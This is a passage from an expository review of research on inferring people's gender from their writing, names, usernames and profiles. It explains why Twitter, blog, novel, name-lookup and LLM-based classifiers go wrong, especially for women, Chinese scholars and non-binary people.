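### What 14,464 Twitter users' words revealed

Bamman and colleagues wanted to know what such averages hide. Between January and June 2011 they collected 9,212,118 tweets by 14,464 users in the United States. To exclude celebrities, companies and spam, they kept only people who exchanged public messages with between four and 100 contacts. They labelled each user as a man or a woman by looking up the first name in US government records, where the median user's name belonged to one gender 99.6% of the time.

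They first built an ordinary classifier, a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words. It labelled 88.0% of held-out users correctly. Always answering "man" would have scored 56%, the share of men in the data.

Next they listed the strongest gender markers, words that one gender group uses more than another in a given collection. Emoticons, pronouns, "omg" and most kinship terms marked women. Technology words, numbers and swear words marked men. Several markers from earlier research did not hold on Twitter. Articles such as "the", which had marked men in books and blogs, showed no association with gender. In the 2007 blog study, by contrast, women had used the words in the "swearing" group more than men, although that group also contained milder words such as "stupid" and "crazy".

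Bamman and colleagues then removed some men so that half of the users were women, and had an algorithm sort the users by vocabulary alone. It assigned each user at random to one of 20 clusters, calculated the average word counts of each cluster, moved each user to the cluster with the closest average, and repeated the last two steps until the clusters stopped changing. Of the 17 clusters with at least 100 users, 14 were at least 60% women or at least 60% men. If vocabulary had nothing to do with gender, each cluster should have been about half women.

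Not all of these clusters differed in the way the averages suggest. The table gives frequencies per 100 words. Informal spellings are pronounceable words that are not in a standard dictionary, such as "luv" and "nah", and named entities are mostly people, teams, companies and products.

| Users, with typical words | Share of women | Dictionary words | Informal spellings | Named entities | Taboo words |
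|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100% | 74.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| All men | 0% | 74.9 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 0.69 |
| "hubs", "recipe", "fabric" | 89.6% | 75.6 | 1.93 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| "gop", "senate", "unions" | 27.5% | 75.4 | 1.41 | 3.10 | 0.23 |
| "finna", "wyd", "lmaoo" | 26.2% | 69.0 | 11.16 | 2.01 | 2.32 |
| "api", "developers", "plugin" | 14.6% | 77.7 | 1.27 | 2.03 | 0.34 |
| "#nhl", "#knicks", "qb" | 10.6% | 75.9 | 1.67 | 3.78 | 0.36 |

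On average, women used fewer dictionary words than men and more informal spellings. But members of the cluster with the largest share of women used more dictionary words than the average man and far fewer informal spellings. Bamman and colleagues suggest that the women in this cluster may be older, since its most typical word, "hubs", is short for "husband". This fits the blog study, in which age and gender were hard to separate.

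About three-quarters of the users in the "finna" cluster were men, yet the cluster had more than three times as many informal spellings as the average woman. Anyone who took informal spelling as a sign that the writer was a woman would be wrong about most of these users. Bamman and colleagues connect the cluster's vocabulary with African American English, in which "finna" means "fixing to". The clusters about software and professional sport were also mostly men, but their tweets contained fewer taboo words than women's tweets did on average.

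The clusters suggest that men used more named entities because more men than women in this sample wrote about subjects such as sport, politics and technology. People who write about basketball, for example, have to name teams and players. Women in the clusters about these subjects used named entities about as often as the men in the same clusters, and much more often than men did on average. Topic is a simpler explanation for the difference than the old idea that men write to inform and women to connect.

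The clusters are partly arbitrary. The researchers chose to have 20, and another number would have produced different groups. They also described the clusters from a handful of typical words. Still, the reversals appear in measured frequencies, and even one large cluster shows that a rule about women's writing can fail for a whole group of women.

### People whose language does not match their label

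The sorting put 1,242 men in clusters dominated by women and 1,052 women in clusters dominated by men, together roughly 18% of the users sorted. Bamman and colleagues looked at whom these users talked to in order to see whether they differed in other ways. A developer of classifiers might instead treat them as noise.

Across the whole sample, 63% of connections were between people of the same gender, and the share tended to be higher for people whose language the classifier rated more typical of their gender. Women's contacts were 58% women on average, but the figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose language it rated most typical of women and 40% for the tenth it rated least typical. Men's contacts were 67% men on average, with 78% for the most typical tenth and 49% for the least typical. The correlation between classifier score and the gender mix of contacts was 0.38 for women and 0.33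 for men, so the tendency is clear but has many exceptions.

An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the blog post *The he's and she's of Twitter*, reports that women in the sports clusters had far more male friends than the average woman, though fewer than the men in those clusters. People may adapt their language to their friends, choose friends who already talk as they do, or meet them through a shared interest that has its own vocabulary. Data collected at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, but all three make it less likely that a surprising score is just a counting error.

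Mislabelled users could also explain part of this pattern, a possibility Bamman and colleagues do not rule out. Suppose 2% of the users labelled as women were really men with unusual or invented names. Their language would resemble that of other men, so nearly all of them might fall into the tenth of "women" with the least typical language, making up a fifth of that group. If their contacts also resembled those of other men, the average share of women among the group's contacts would fall from 58% to about 53%. The actual figure was 40%, so mislabelling on this scale could not explain most of the pattern.

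The name lookup also limits what the study can show about gender. It had no non-binary label, so it would label a non-binary user called Emily as a woman. If Emily's tweets resembled those of the sports fans, she would count as a woman with unusual language. Bamman and colleagues acknowledge that some users may not give their true names, and they draw conclusions about groups rather than individuals. But they criticise the two-category approach using data with only two categories, so they can show variety among men and among women but nothing about people who are neither.

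### The house of mirrors

Bamman and colleagues also make a broader criticism of how researchers interpret accurate classifiers. Researchers usually list the words with the largest weights and describe them as men's and women's language. Because this analysis starts with two groups, it can only find differences between them. It cannot show that one group of women writes more like a group of men than like other women. Bamman and colleagues compare such an analysis to a "house of mirrors", because its findings will reflect the initial assumption that gender is binary.

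Larson applies the comparison to the sorority and fraternity data, where Twitter profiles and posts helped determine who counted as a man or a woman. Posts by the same people were then used as evidence of how men and women write.

The argument can be taken too far, because a classifier with two labels can fail. If words had no connection with the labels, the Twitter classifier would have scored about 56%, not 88%. A classifier trained to separate people born in spring from people born in autumn would presumably do no better than chance. A successful split therefore shows that word use is related to the labels, but not whether two labels are enough. People in different occupations also write differently, which doesn't mean that there are only two occupations.

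Bamman and colleagues also accept that a two-category analysis may be adequate if the only goal is to predict gender from text, but they object to using it to describe how men and women write.

### Holding genre and topic constant

If topic and genre explain much of what a classifier learns, men and women writing the same kind of text should be harder to tell apart. Herring and Paolillo tested this on blogs. They distinguished diary entries, which are about the blogger's own life, from filter entries, which comment on outside events. Their random sample had so few filter blogs by women that they had to look for more elsewhere. The final set had 127 entries from 44 blogs, split almost evenly by gender and by genre.

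They counted words that Argamon and Koppel's research had associated with women, mainly personal pronouns, and words it had associated with men, such as articles and numbers. Neither set had a significant overall relationship with the blogger's gender. Genre was the better predictor. Diaries contained more of the "female" words and filters more of the "male" words, although the effect for the "male" words was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). A few individual words differed by gender, but these differences were nearly as likely to contradict the earlier research as to support it. For example, men used "you" more often, although it was supposed to be a female marker.

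A text's topic affects these word counts, because it is hard to write about one's own day without "I" or about foreign policy without "the". In one of their examples, a man writes in a diary entry about his lack of sleep and says he has to go and shoot a plastic stool. He uses "I" and its other forms 14 times in 194 words, and the entry contains more "female" words than "male" ones. In another, a woman's comment on the Iraq war contains "the" 11 times in 158 words and looks male by the same count.

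Herring and Paolillo also pasted 66 of the entries into the Gender Genie, the public version of the 2003 research. It identified the blogger's gender correctly in 45.5% of cases. When they counted "female" as diary and "male" as filter, it identified the genre correctly in 61%. With only 66 entries, the first figure is no different from chance, and the second is not much better.

The study is too small to rule out modest differences between men and women, and it does not show that gender has no influence on blogs. Herring and Paolillo stress that women wrote more of the diaries and men nearly all of the filters. If social norms steer women towards diaries, the choice of genre is one way people do gender, and holding genre constant removes that influence from the comparison. A classifier can use the difference in genre to predict most bloggers' gender, but its errors will fall on the women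 who write about politics and the men who write about their feelings.

Bloggers choose their own subjects, but Herring and Paolillo describe an experiment in which Anna Janssen and Tamar Murachver asked students to write either about social and emotional matters or about politics. The subject had the largest effect on the students' language. They used more features associated with women in the emotional passages and more features associated with men in the political ones.

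Larson studied court memoranda written by first-year students at two American law schools. Nearly everything about the task was fixed, since the students often wrote about the same invented dispute and their grades depended on following the conventions. They reported their own gender when they uploaded their work, according to the description of the dataset, *First-Year Law Students' Court Memoranda*. Larson measured stylistic features that earlier studies had linked to gender. In his dissertation, *Gender/Genre* (2015), he reports no pattern of difference between the men and the women.

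In Georgia Tech's *Actually, Men and Women Don’t Communicate Differently, at Least In Writing* (2016), Larson says that nobody reading the memoranda could have detected a gender difference either. He did not test this, since he measured selected features by computer and did not ask readers to guess the writers' gender. The headline is also too broad, because Larson says that men and women may write differently in informal settings such as social media. His finding is most relevant to classifying professional documents, where it suggests that the best-known features will help little.

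### Bestsellers and prize nominees

Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017), in *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, carried out a similar check on novels. They began with 401 Dutch-language bestsellers and popular library books, split almost equally between female and male authors. A program counted words in 66 categories, and 48 of the categories differed significantly between women and men. Women used more words for emotions, social life and the home, while men used more numbers and words about work. These initial results fit familiar stereotypes.

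Even large average differences leave a lot of overlap. Pronouns made up 12.6% of the words in the average novel by a woman and 10.1% in the average novel by a man, one of the widest gaps in the study. If pronoun rates follow a bell curve with the reported spread, a cut-off halfway between these averages would misclassify about 26% of the women and 28% of the men.

Koolen and van Cranenburgh also saw that the two groups of books differed in more than the author's gender. In general fiction, more of the books originally written in Dutch were by men, and more of the translations were by women. The "literary thriller" is a Dutch subgenre with a recognisable style, and a female author is part of its formula. They therefore assembled a second set of 50 novels, all originally in Dutch and all nominated for one of two major literary prizes. In this set, none of the differences between men and women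 was significant. However, the set was so small that only a large difference could have reached significance, and the gap between the averages widened in five categories, including words for positive emotions.

The classifier gave a clearer result. Koolen and van Cranenburgh trained it on the bestsellers and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. Its average F1 was 82.9 on held-out bestsellers and 70.6 on the prize nominees. The errors were very uneven:

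| Prize-nominated novels | Classified as by a woman | Classified as by a man |
|---|---|---|
| By women (24) | 12 | 12 |
| By men (26) | 2 | 24 |

The classifier labelled half of the women as men. Male and female literary novelists may write more alike than male and female bestselling authors do. Or the classifier may have learned what bestsellers by women are like and failed to recognise other kinds of writing by women. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the classifier was never trained on literary prize nominees. In either case, using it to compare male and female nominees would give a distorted result, since 36 of the 50 books would appear to be by men.

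The set also included a novel that a transgender man had published before his transition. Koolen and van Cranenburgh had to choose a label and counted him among the men. A dataset labelled from the name on the cover might have listed the same novel as a woman's.

### When people guess instead

A classifier may make a mistake because the program is weak or because the text contains few clues. To find out how well people can do the task, Nguyen and colleagues set up an online game in which players guessed the gender and age of Dutch Twitter users. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets from each user, with names replaced and links removed. The game attracted thousands of players, and the researchers analysed 41,989 guesses about 200 users, an average of 210 per user.

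The majority guess was correct for 168 of the 200 users, or 84%. Individual players who made at least seven guesses were right 71% of the time on average, about the same as a logistic regression, which scored 69%. Pooling guesses helps because players' mistakes partly cancel out.

The majority of players and the program were both wrong about 21 users. One user the players misjudged was a 16-year-old boy who wrote "loveyou" and used hearts. Of the 181 players who guessed his gender, 77% thought he was a girl. He talked mostly with female friends on his account, so he may have picked up their style, which would fit the link between language and contacts in the American data. Another was a 40-year-old woman who joked about falling flat on her face at the same time as the Dutch cabinet. Only 46% of players thought she was a woman.

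Nguyen and colleagues conclude that between 10.5% and 16% of Dutch Twitter users do not write in the way that people associate with their sex, and they doubt that programs using only text can do much better. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because three-fifths of the 200 users were under 20, and nobody saw more than 40 tweets by any of them. Bamman and colleagues had more than 600 tweets per user on average, which may be one reason their classifier scored 88%. More text might have made some of the 21 users easier to classify and others, like the boy with the hearts, harder.

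The players' disagreements are more informative than their score, because players should have agreed about almost everyone if people wrote in two distinct ways. They agreed about some users but were divided about many others. When Nguyen and colleagues ordered the users by the share of players who had guessed "male", the men and women overlapped considerably. The classifier's scores followed a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Although it was trained only on the labels "male" and "female", it had learned something close to readers' expectations.

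That order reflects how readers perceive a few dozen tweets, so a position in the middle does not mean that someone is non-binary. The woman who joked about the cabinet was near the middle because her tweets contained few cues to her gender. A non-binary person who likes hearts and stretched spellings would be near one end. The game could not have shown where non-binary people fall, because annotators had already recorded every user as male or female, and players could choose only those two answers.

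### Whether newer models change the picture

Counting words ignores what they mean in context. Lucy and Mendelsohn (2018), in *Using Sentiment Induction to Understand Variation in Gendered Online Communities*, cite earlier research in which "insane" was negative in a Reddit forum for women but positive in one about sport. They then measured how approvingly or disapprovingly nine forums aimed at men or at women used thousands of words. The two most similar forums were r/askmen and r/askwomen. The forums for men's and women's fashion advice shared much of their vocabulary but had different sets of users. A word-based classifier could therefore have trouble identifying the gender of people who discuss clothes.

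The 2026 systems can use context. The embedding-based Reddit classifier and the Llama model that inferred the gender of ChatGPT users may recognise when "insane" is praise, which ought to improve prediction. The problems with labels and genre remain, because a model that uses context better is also better at detecting a writer's topic, age and occupation. To find out whether it has learned anything more about gender, researchers would still have to compare people writing the same kind of text, and use labels that those people chose from more than two options.

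Language models can also make finer comparisons than word counts allow. Early classifiers treated "she" as a sign of a female author, although a novelist's use of "she" depends on how many of the characters are women. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) separates the author's gender from the character's. The researchers extracted physical descriptions of characters from 100 works of fiction published before 1923 and used a model to predict how masculine or feminine readers would find each description. Male and female authors differed in how much feminine-sounding description they gave to male characters, but they followed the same convention in their use of masculine-sounding description.

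## Tests of name and username predictors against self-reported gender

Names have an advantage over prose as a clue to gender because a person's name stays the same whatever they write. Name-based predictors also tend to score higher than text-based ones, often around 95%. But parents usually choose a name to suit the sex recorded at birth, and most researchers testing these predictors have taken their gender labels from photographs, web pages or the names themselves rather than asking people their gender.

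### How name lookup works

A lookup starts from reference data, such as the US Social Security Administration's records of baby names. For each name, the program counts the people recorded as male and the people recorded as female. Under the majority rule, it then gives everyone with that name the more common label.

Suppose women make up 85% of the people with a certain name. The program labels all of them "female" and is wrong about 15 in every 100. More data about the name would not help, because a more exact percentage does not identify the exceptions. Statisticians call this unavoidable minimum the Bayes error rate.

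A program can avoid some of these errors by using a threshold, such as answering only when at least 90% of a name's bearers share one gender. It then returns "unknown" for the 85% name, which prevents 15 errors but also loses 85 correct answers. The table applies the same reasoning to an invented group of 1,000 people.

| Share of the more common gender | People | Errors, majority rule | Errors, 80% threshold | Errors, 90% threshold |
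|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 85% | 100 | 15 | 15 | All unknown |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | All unknown | All unknown |
| Total | 1,000 | 63 of 1,000 labelled | 23 of 900 labelled | 8 of 800 labelled |

The error rate falls from 6.3% to 2.6% and then to 1.0%. But the strictest rule leaves 200 people without a label, and the majority rule would have labeled 145 of them correctly.

Researchers who only need a total can add up the probabilities instead of classifying each person. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of the Leslies in the reference data are women, the majority rule counts 100 Leslies as 100 women, while adding the probabilities gives 77 women and 23 men.

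This works only if the new Leslies resemble those in the reference data. Women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender but 33% of its section on mathematical sociology, so a Leslie in the first section is more likely to be a woman, even though a lookup table gives the same probability for both sections.

### Why better tools make little difference

In *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023) studied why name classifiers fail. They built a free classifier from 36 public sources covering more than 150 countries and 500,000 names. They then sorted the names in three test sets by how strongly each was linked to one gender, and called a name strongly gendered if at least 90% of its bearers had the same recorded gender.

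| Kind of name | Examples | Share of people in the test sets | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly gendered and well documented | Anita, Jose, Fatima | 76–88% | About 99% |
| Gender depends on country or decade | Andrea, Toru, Alexis | 5–9% | 78–85% |
| Weakly gendered | Akira, Leslie, Kim | 4–8% | About 70% |

Most people's names are easy to classify by gender, so any competent tool scores well. On a set of 5,778 academic authors, the free classifier and four paid services all matched between 93.8% and 95.4% of the labels. Namsor, one of the paid services, scored lowest but was the only tool to label everyone. For names missing from the 36 sources, it did about as well as a program that labels everyone male and so mislabels every woman.

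Adding a country to the name did not reliably improve predictions either, even with names like Jean, which usually belongs to a man in France and often to a woman in the United States. Van Buskirk and colleagues had to guess each person's origin from their full name, and using this guess changed few of the gender labels. They conclude that existing tools are close to the best accuracy possible from names.

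Strict thresholds can make individual labels more reliable but the estimated share of men less accurate. In a set of language-technology researchers, 85% of the men but only 78% of the women had strongly gendered, well-documented names. Men made up 72.7% of the set. Counting everyone the classifier labelled put their share at 73.2%, and counting only people with these names put it at 74.5%.

Guariglia Migliore, D'Agostino and colleagues (2025), in *Improving fair name-based prediction of gender in scientific communities*, instead adjust the threshold until the program performs about equally well for men and women. This is fairer to individuals, but it does not guarantee a correct total. If the program misclassifies 5% of 800 men and 5% of 200 women, it labels 40 men as women and 10 women as men, so it reports 230 women instead of 200.

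Van Buskirk and colleagues used three test sets, but only one contained self-identified gender, from 7,188 American academics who had answered the question "What is your gender?" They left out respondents who chose "Other identity" or preferred not to say (fewer than 1%), so even this test could not show how the predictors classify non-binary people.

### The survey of 19,924 scholars

Lockhart and colleagues included non-binary people in their test. They emailed 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 agreed to take a survey. Respondents could answer one question with "man", "woman", "non-binary" or a self-description. They answered a separate question about whether they considered themselves transgender, so nobody had to choose between "transgender" and "woman".

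The researchers ran the authors' published names through four tools: the commercial service Genderize, the machine-learning program M3-Inference, and two R packages, gender and predictrace. They counted an error whenever a tool's label differed from the person's own answer. If a tool returned "unknown", they left that person out, which favored the tools.

Genderize, the most popular of the four tools, misclassified 4.6% of people. The gender package had a slightly lower error rate of 4.4%, and all four tools showed the same general pattern. Genderize misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. Given the overall rate and group sizes, that implies error rates of about 1.9% for men and 6.6% for women.

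| Group | Share misgendered by Genderize |
|---|---|
| Men | About 1.9% |
| Women | About 6.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

Most of the errors for transgender people came from the lack of a non-binary category. About half of the 97 transgender scholars were also non-binary, and they accounted for 92% of the group's errors. That leaves about four errors among roughly 46 transgender men and women, or about one in eleven. Most of these men and women had evidently published under names typical of their gender. The numbers are too small for a precise rate, but name-based prediction seems much less of a problem for transgender people whose names match their gender than for non-binary people.

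Errors about non-binary people also raise the error rates for other groups they belong to. Non-binary people made up 52% of the gay people and 60% of the people with disabilities whom Genderize misgendered. This overlap explains only part of the higher rate for people with disabilities, because among cisgender people Genderize still misgendered those with disabilities 60% more often than those without. Lockhart and colleagues suggest several possible links between disability, gender and naming, but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

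Only 14% of the authors responded, and people with strong feelings about gender may have been more or less willing to take part. The overall rate among all authors, let alone Twitter users, could therefore differ from 4.6%. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to be more reliable. The gaps between groups persisted when the researchers accepted only labels with at least 99% confidence.

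### How accuracy hides a small group

Genderize was wrong about every non-binary scholar and still had an overall accuracy of about 95%. To isolate the effect of those errors, imagine a tool that labels every man and woman in the survey correctly and all 139 non-binary scholars incorrectly:

accuracy = (19,924 − 139) / 19,924 = 99.3%

Failing on all 139 non-binary scholars lowers Genderize's overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The article's text gives the count as 139, but its chart of Genderize's errors shows 150 non-binary people in a total of 18,346 men, women and non-binary people, which would make the drop 0.8 points.

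An error rate of 4.6% among 18,346 people means about 844 errors. The 150 non-binary people were 0.8% of the sample but account for about 18% of those errors.

A developer who looks only at accuracy has little reason to focus on errors for non-binary people. Correcting the labels of 150 women would raise the score as much as correcting those of all 150 non-binary people, and would reduce the error rate for women by two points. Better name data might correct the women's labels, but it would not help non-binary people unless the tool had a third label. Even a third label would not be enough, because US federal birth records list no non-binary babies, so the tool could not learn from them which names to associate with that label.

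### Names from other languages, initials and changed names

A database that stores Chinese names in the Latin alphabet can lose information that a gender predictor needs. 张伟 is a masculine name and 张薇 a feminine one, but both become "Zhang Wei", so a program that receives only the Latin letters cannot tell them apart. In one test set, Van Buskirk and colleagues found that 47% of people whose names appeared to be Chinese had names that were either weakly gendered or missing from the reference data, compared with 5% of people whose names appeared to be English. A strict threshold would avoid many errors about Chinese scientists, but it would also remove nearly half of them from the study.

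Among the survey respondents whom Genderize misgendered, women made up 76% of the Chinese and 88% of the Vietnamese, but only 46% of the Japanese. Error rates were much lower for Indian and Japanese scholars than for Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, so a single rate for "Asian" names would mislead. Spanish names keep more of their gender information in English-language databases, and Genderize made fewer errors with them. Lockhart and colleagues warn that this may make users overconfident about Latino populations.

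Initials give a name-based predictor no first name to use. Guariglia Migliore and colleagues cite a study in which 31% of author names in the Web of Science, a large database of publications, consisted only of initials and a surname. Their software searches another database for the full names, which improves coverage. Often the initials are only a journal's house style, but some authors use them so that readers will not judge them by gender, and the software undoes that choice.

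A database may keep a person's old name after they change it, so a program can correctly identify the gender associated with that name and still misgender the person. Among scholars who had changed their first name, Genderize misgendered 1% of men, 9% of women and 69% of transgender people. The 69% figure does not show how often old names caused the errors, because many of these transgender people were non-binary and no name would have produced the right label.

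### Language models as name predictors

General language models can guess gender from a name without a lookup table. Domínguez-Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names*, gave two versions of ChatGPT the full names of 5,779 academics whose gender earlier researchers had labelled using web searches. ChatGPT matched more than 96% of the labels, while the commercial services Namsor and Gender-API scored about three points lower. Domínguez-Díaz and colleagues left out 1,297 people whose gender the searches had not established.

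The prompt asked for "f" or "m", and ChatGPT almost always gave one of them. When the researchers asked for its confidence, it returned 0.99 in nearly every case and 0.75 in the rest. A researcher cannot set a useful threshold with only two values, so the three extra points of accuracy come without a way to tell which answers to distrust.

Some of that accuracy may come from training data about the people rather than from their names. *Gender Inference* (2023) tested ChatGPT and commercial tools on the names of Olympic athletes. ChatGPT did at least as well as Namsor, and every tool did better on medallists than on other athletes. A language model's training data probably includes text about many medallists, and perhaps about many of the academics too. If the model sometimes relies on that text instead of inferring gender from the name, it would do less well with people nobody has written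 about.

*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) added "neutral" as a third label. It counted a name as neutral in a given year if birth records showed that at least 10% of the babies given it were girls and at least 10% were boys. The table shows how often various models identified each kind of American name correctly.

| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
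| GPT-3.5 | 91.6% | 96.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 2 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 99.7% |
| BERT, trained on birth records | 84.5% | 89.3% | 90.6% |

Llama 2 classified nearly everything as neutral, and the other three general models rarely predicted that category when it was correct. BERT, an older and much smaller model, did far better after training on labelled names.

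When You and colleagues supplied the birth year, Claude 3 Haiku's score on neutral names fell from 30.0% to 7.0%, although the year should have helped with names whose use has changed. "Victory", for example, was a male name in 1933, a female name in 2000 and a neutral one in 2016. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may use the neutral category better. A neutral name is not evidence that someone is non-binary, since most people called Leslie are men or women.

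Newer models can still rely too much on a name when they have better information. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on sentences that paired names with pronouns in unusual ways. Most were still prone to bias from the name. This matters more to a non-binary person with a conventional name than the tests of guessing gender do, because the text has already given the person's pronouns.

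### What a username reveals

A username-based predictor first has to find meaningful parts in a string without spaces. If it searches for known first names, it may assign a fan the gender of a favourite singer whose name is in the username. Short letter sequences can also mislead it. Jaech and Ostendorf (2015) point out in *What Your Username Says About You* that "guy" appears in the surname "Nguyen" and "miss" in "mission".

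They tried to avoid such accidents by having an algorithm learn which chunks recur in 1.5 million Snapchat usernames and then split each handle into those chunks. The classifier compares how common each chunk is in men's and women's handles, and multiplies the ratios. Suppose "mike" is 20 times as common in men's handles as in women's, and "loves" is half as common. If men and women are equally numerous, the calculation for "lovesmike" is

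odds that the owner is a man = 20 × 0.5 = 10 to 1

The program assigns a 91% probability that the owner is a man, but the owner may be Mike's girlfriend. The ratios are invented, but the method is inherently prone to this mistake because it uses how often a chunk occurs, not what it means in the handle. Jokes cause the same problem, since the owner of "angrygrandma" need not be a grandmother. Hobbies do too. If more men than women in the training data mention hockey, the program will assign a higher probability of being a man to a woman who puts it in her handle.

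Jaech and Ostendorf tested the method on 44,000 usernames from the dating site OkCupid, half from men seeking women and half from women seeking men. The error rate was 28.7% with letter sequences, 27.8% with the learned chunks, and 25.8% with the chunks after further training on unlabelled Snapchat names. Guessing would have been wrong half the time, so usernames carry some information about gender.

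Even that result may overstate how well usernames predict gender. People on a dating site have a reason to advertise their gender, and the most informative chunks of usernames included "guy", "girl" and "lady". On other sites, some people have a reason to hide it. Hallapaju (2024), in *Gendered Language and Misinterpretations of User Gender on Reddit*, cites research suggesting that women are more likely than men to choose a username that does not reveal their gender. The OkCupid sample also left out people seeking a partner of the same gender and had no non-binary group.

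### Whole profiles on Twitter and YouTube

Profiles contain more clues to a user's gender than the username alone. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017) describes a study in which adding names to a text-based predictor raised its accuracy from 83% to 87%. In another study, a program predicted gender with 71.4% accuracy using only five colours from users' Twitter profiles.

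Fränti, Järviö and colleagues, in *Beyond names*, compared several methods on 343,149 Twitter accounts, mostly from the United States, Britain and Australia. They had no self-reports, so they measured agreement with students' hand labels for a sample of accounts.

| Method | Accounts labelled | Agreement with students |
|---|---|---|
| M3, 50% threshold | 63% | 65% |
| First names, 95% threshold | 44% | 72% |
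| M3, 95% threshold | 28% | 79% |
| Stated pronouns | 3% | 96% |

The first-name method did much worse here than on lists of academics, even with a strict threshold. Twitter users can enter anything as a name, and a program may pick out a word that isn't a name. M3 ran without profile pictures, which would have improved its results. The students labelled 35% of their accounts as female, so labelling every account male would have matched their labels about 65% of the time, the same as M3 at its looser threshold. Raising M3's threshold improved agreement by 14 points but more than halved the number of accounts it labelled.

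The 96% result for stated pronouns partly measures whether people and programs read the same words in the same way, because the students could read the pronouns too. The method counted 962 accounts as non-binary, but it also counted 835 "she/they" users as female and 430 "he/they" users as male. Some of these 1,265 users may well be non-binary, so a method that reads people's own words can still mislabel them as female or male.

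In *Broadcast your gender*, Seewann, Verwiebe and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller test on 200 German YouTube channels, again with labels from web searches. The labels included "multi-agent" for channels run by couples, groups or organisations. A name dictionary correctly classified about 47% of the channels and Gender-API about 52%. A classifier trained on channel descriptions averaged 70%. Individual men ran 129 of the channels, so always answering "male" would have scored 64.5%, higher than both name methods.

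The predictors' mistakes show why names are hard to find in ordinary text. Gender-API missed the woman's name in "Jana's Welt" ("Jana's World") and classified the channel as male because four men in the tool's database were called "Welt". The dictionary treated "mehr", the German word for "more", as a Persian name. University staff who read the channel descriptions were much more careful. They often declined to answer, but when they labelled a channel as a man's, they were right 97% of the time.

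One creator, Christelle, described themselves in a video as a demiboy, a non-binary identity that is partly male. The staff, the dictionary and Gender-API all classified Christelle as female. Seewann and colleagues had correctly identified Christelle's gender in their own research, but they recoded it as "not available" before training their classifier because Christelle was the only non-binary person in the data and one example was too few to learn from. The classifier therefore had no non-binary category to learn.

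### How Reddit users misread each other

Reddit users often have only a username and a few comments from which to guess another user's gender. Hallapaju searched comments from late 2023 for exchanges in which one user assumed another's gender and the other corrected the mistake. In 60 of the 72 mistakes, the first user assumed the other was a man, and in 10, a woman. The other two were unclear. Many of the mistakes were passing uses of words such as "bro" or "he".

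Hallapaju also examined 16 of the longer threads for features that earlier research had linked to men's or women's language. The users whose gender was misread had used 60 masculine features and 64 feminine ones, and all but one thread had some of each. Their style gave readers little reason to choose "man" so often. Readers seem to have relied on the common belief that most Reddit users are men. A program with no data on a name can similarly score well by always answering "male", and in both cases most of the errors are about women.

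Hallapaju could count only mistakes that someone corrected, so these figures are not error rates. Many users probably don't correct a wrong "he". Hallapaju found no exchange in which a reader assumed someone was non-binary, or in which the person making the correction said they were non-binary.

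## Audits of text classifiers and language models on writing by non-binary people

Most of the datasets described so far include few or no non-binary writers. For their 2023 audit, Jaiswal and colleagues collected 660,000 Reddit comments and 2.05 million Tumblr posts, and labelled 180,000 of the comments and about a million of the posts as written by non-binary authors. With that much text, they could test what existing tools do with non-binary people's writing and whether a classifier can learn to recognise it.

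### Three public tools

The researchers first ran the men's and women's texts through uClassify, Readable and Gender Guesser. The table shows the share of texts that each tool labelled correctly. The averages give men and women equal weight.

| Tool | Men, Reddit | Women, Reddit | Average, Reddit | Men, Tumblr | Women, Tumblr | Average, Tumblr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | 13.4% | 95.1% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 88.8% | 52.2% |
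| Readable | 41.0% | 54.7% | 47.8% | 36.9% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
| Gender Guesser | 55.2% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 54.4% | 48.6% |

These programs did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, since a tool that always gave the same answer would average 50%. The makers of Readable and Gender Guesser claim about 70% accuracy. However, the tools had less text to work with because they had to judge each comment separately, while the researchers who built the early word-count classifiers had whole documents or blogs.

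Readable's "neutral" output also lowers its score. The audit's precision and recall figures imply that it returned "neutral" for about 15% of men's and women's Reddit comments, each of which counted as an error. It classified about 57% of the remaining comments correctly, an accuracy similar to Gender Guesser's.

None of the tools could label a non-binary author correctly, so Jaiswal and colleagues examined their wrong answers. uClassify labeled more than 91% of non-binary authors' texts "female" on both platforms, and "female" was also Readable's most common answer. The researchers conclude that the tools reinforce a belief that non-binary people are effeminate. A simpler explanation for uClassify's results is that it labels nearly everyone "female", as it did for 87% of men's Reddit comments and 95% of women's.

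Jaiswal and colleagues rate Readable the fairest of the three because it labelled about 18% of non-binary authors' Reddit comments and 16.5% of their Tumblr posts "neutral". But the implied figures for men and women are about 15% and 17%, so the label hardly distinguished non-binary authors from anyone else.

The audit is inconsistent about Gender Guesser. According to the results section, the tool labelled about 51% of non-binary authors' texts male on Reddit and about 54% female on Tumblr. The list of conclusions swaps the platforms, and according to the chart caption, every tool labelled more texts female than male on both. The results section is the most likely to be right, since it gives percentages and matches the paper's introduction. On any of these readings, Gender Guesser split non-binary authors' texts almost evenly between two wrong labels.

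### A classifier with a third class

As a remedy, Jaiswal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an existing language model, by training it further on their own examples to classify authors as male, female or non-binary. For each platform, they used 240,000 texts by men, 240,000 by women and 180,000 by non-binary authors, and kept a fifth of them for testing.

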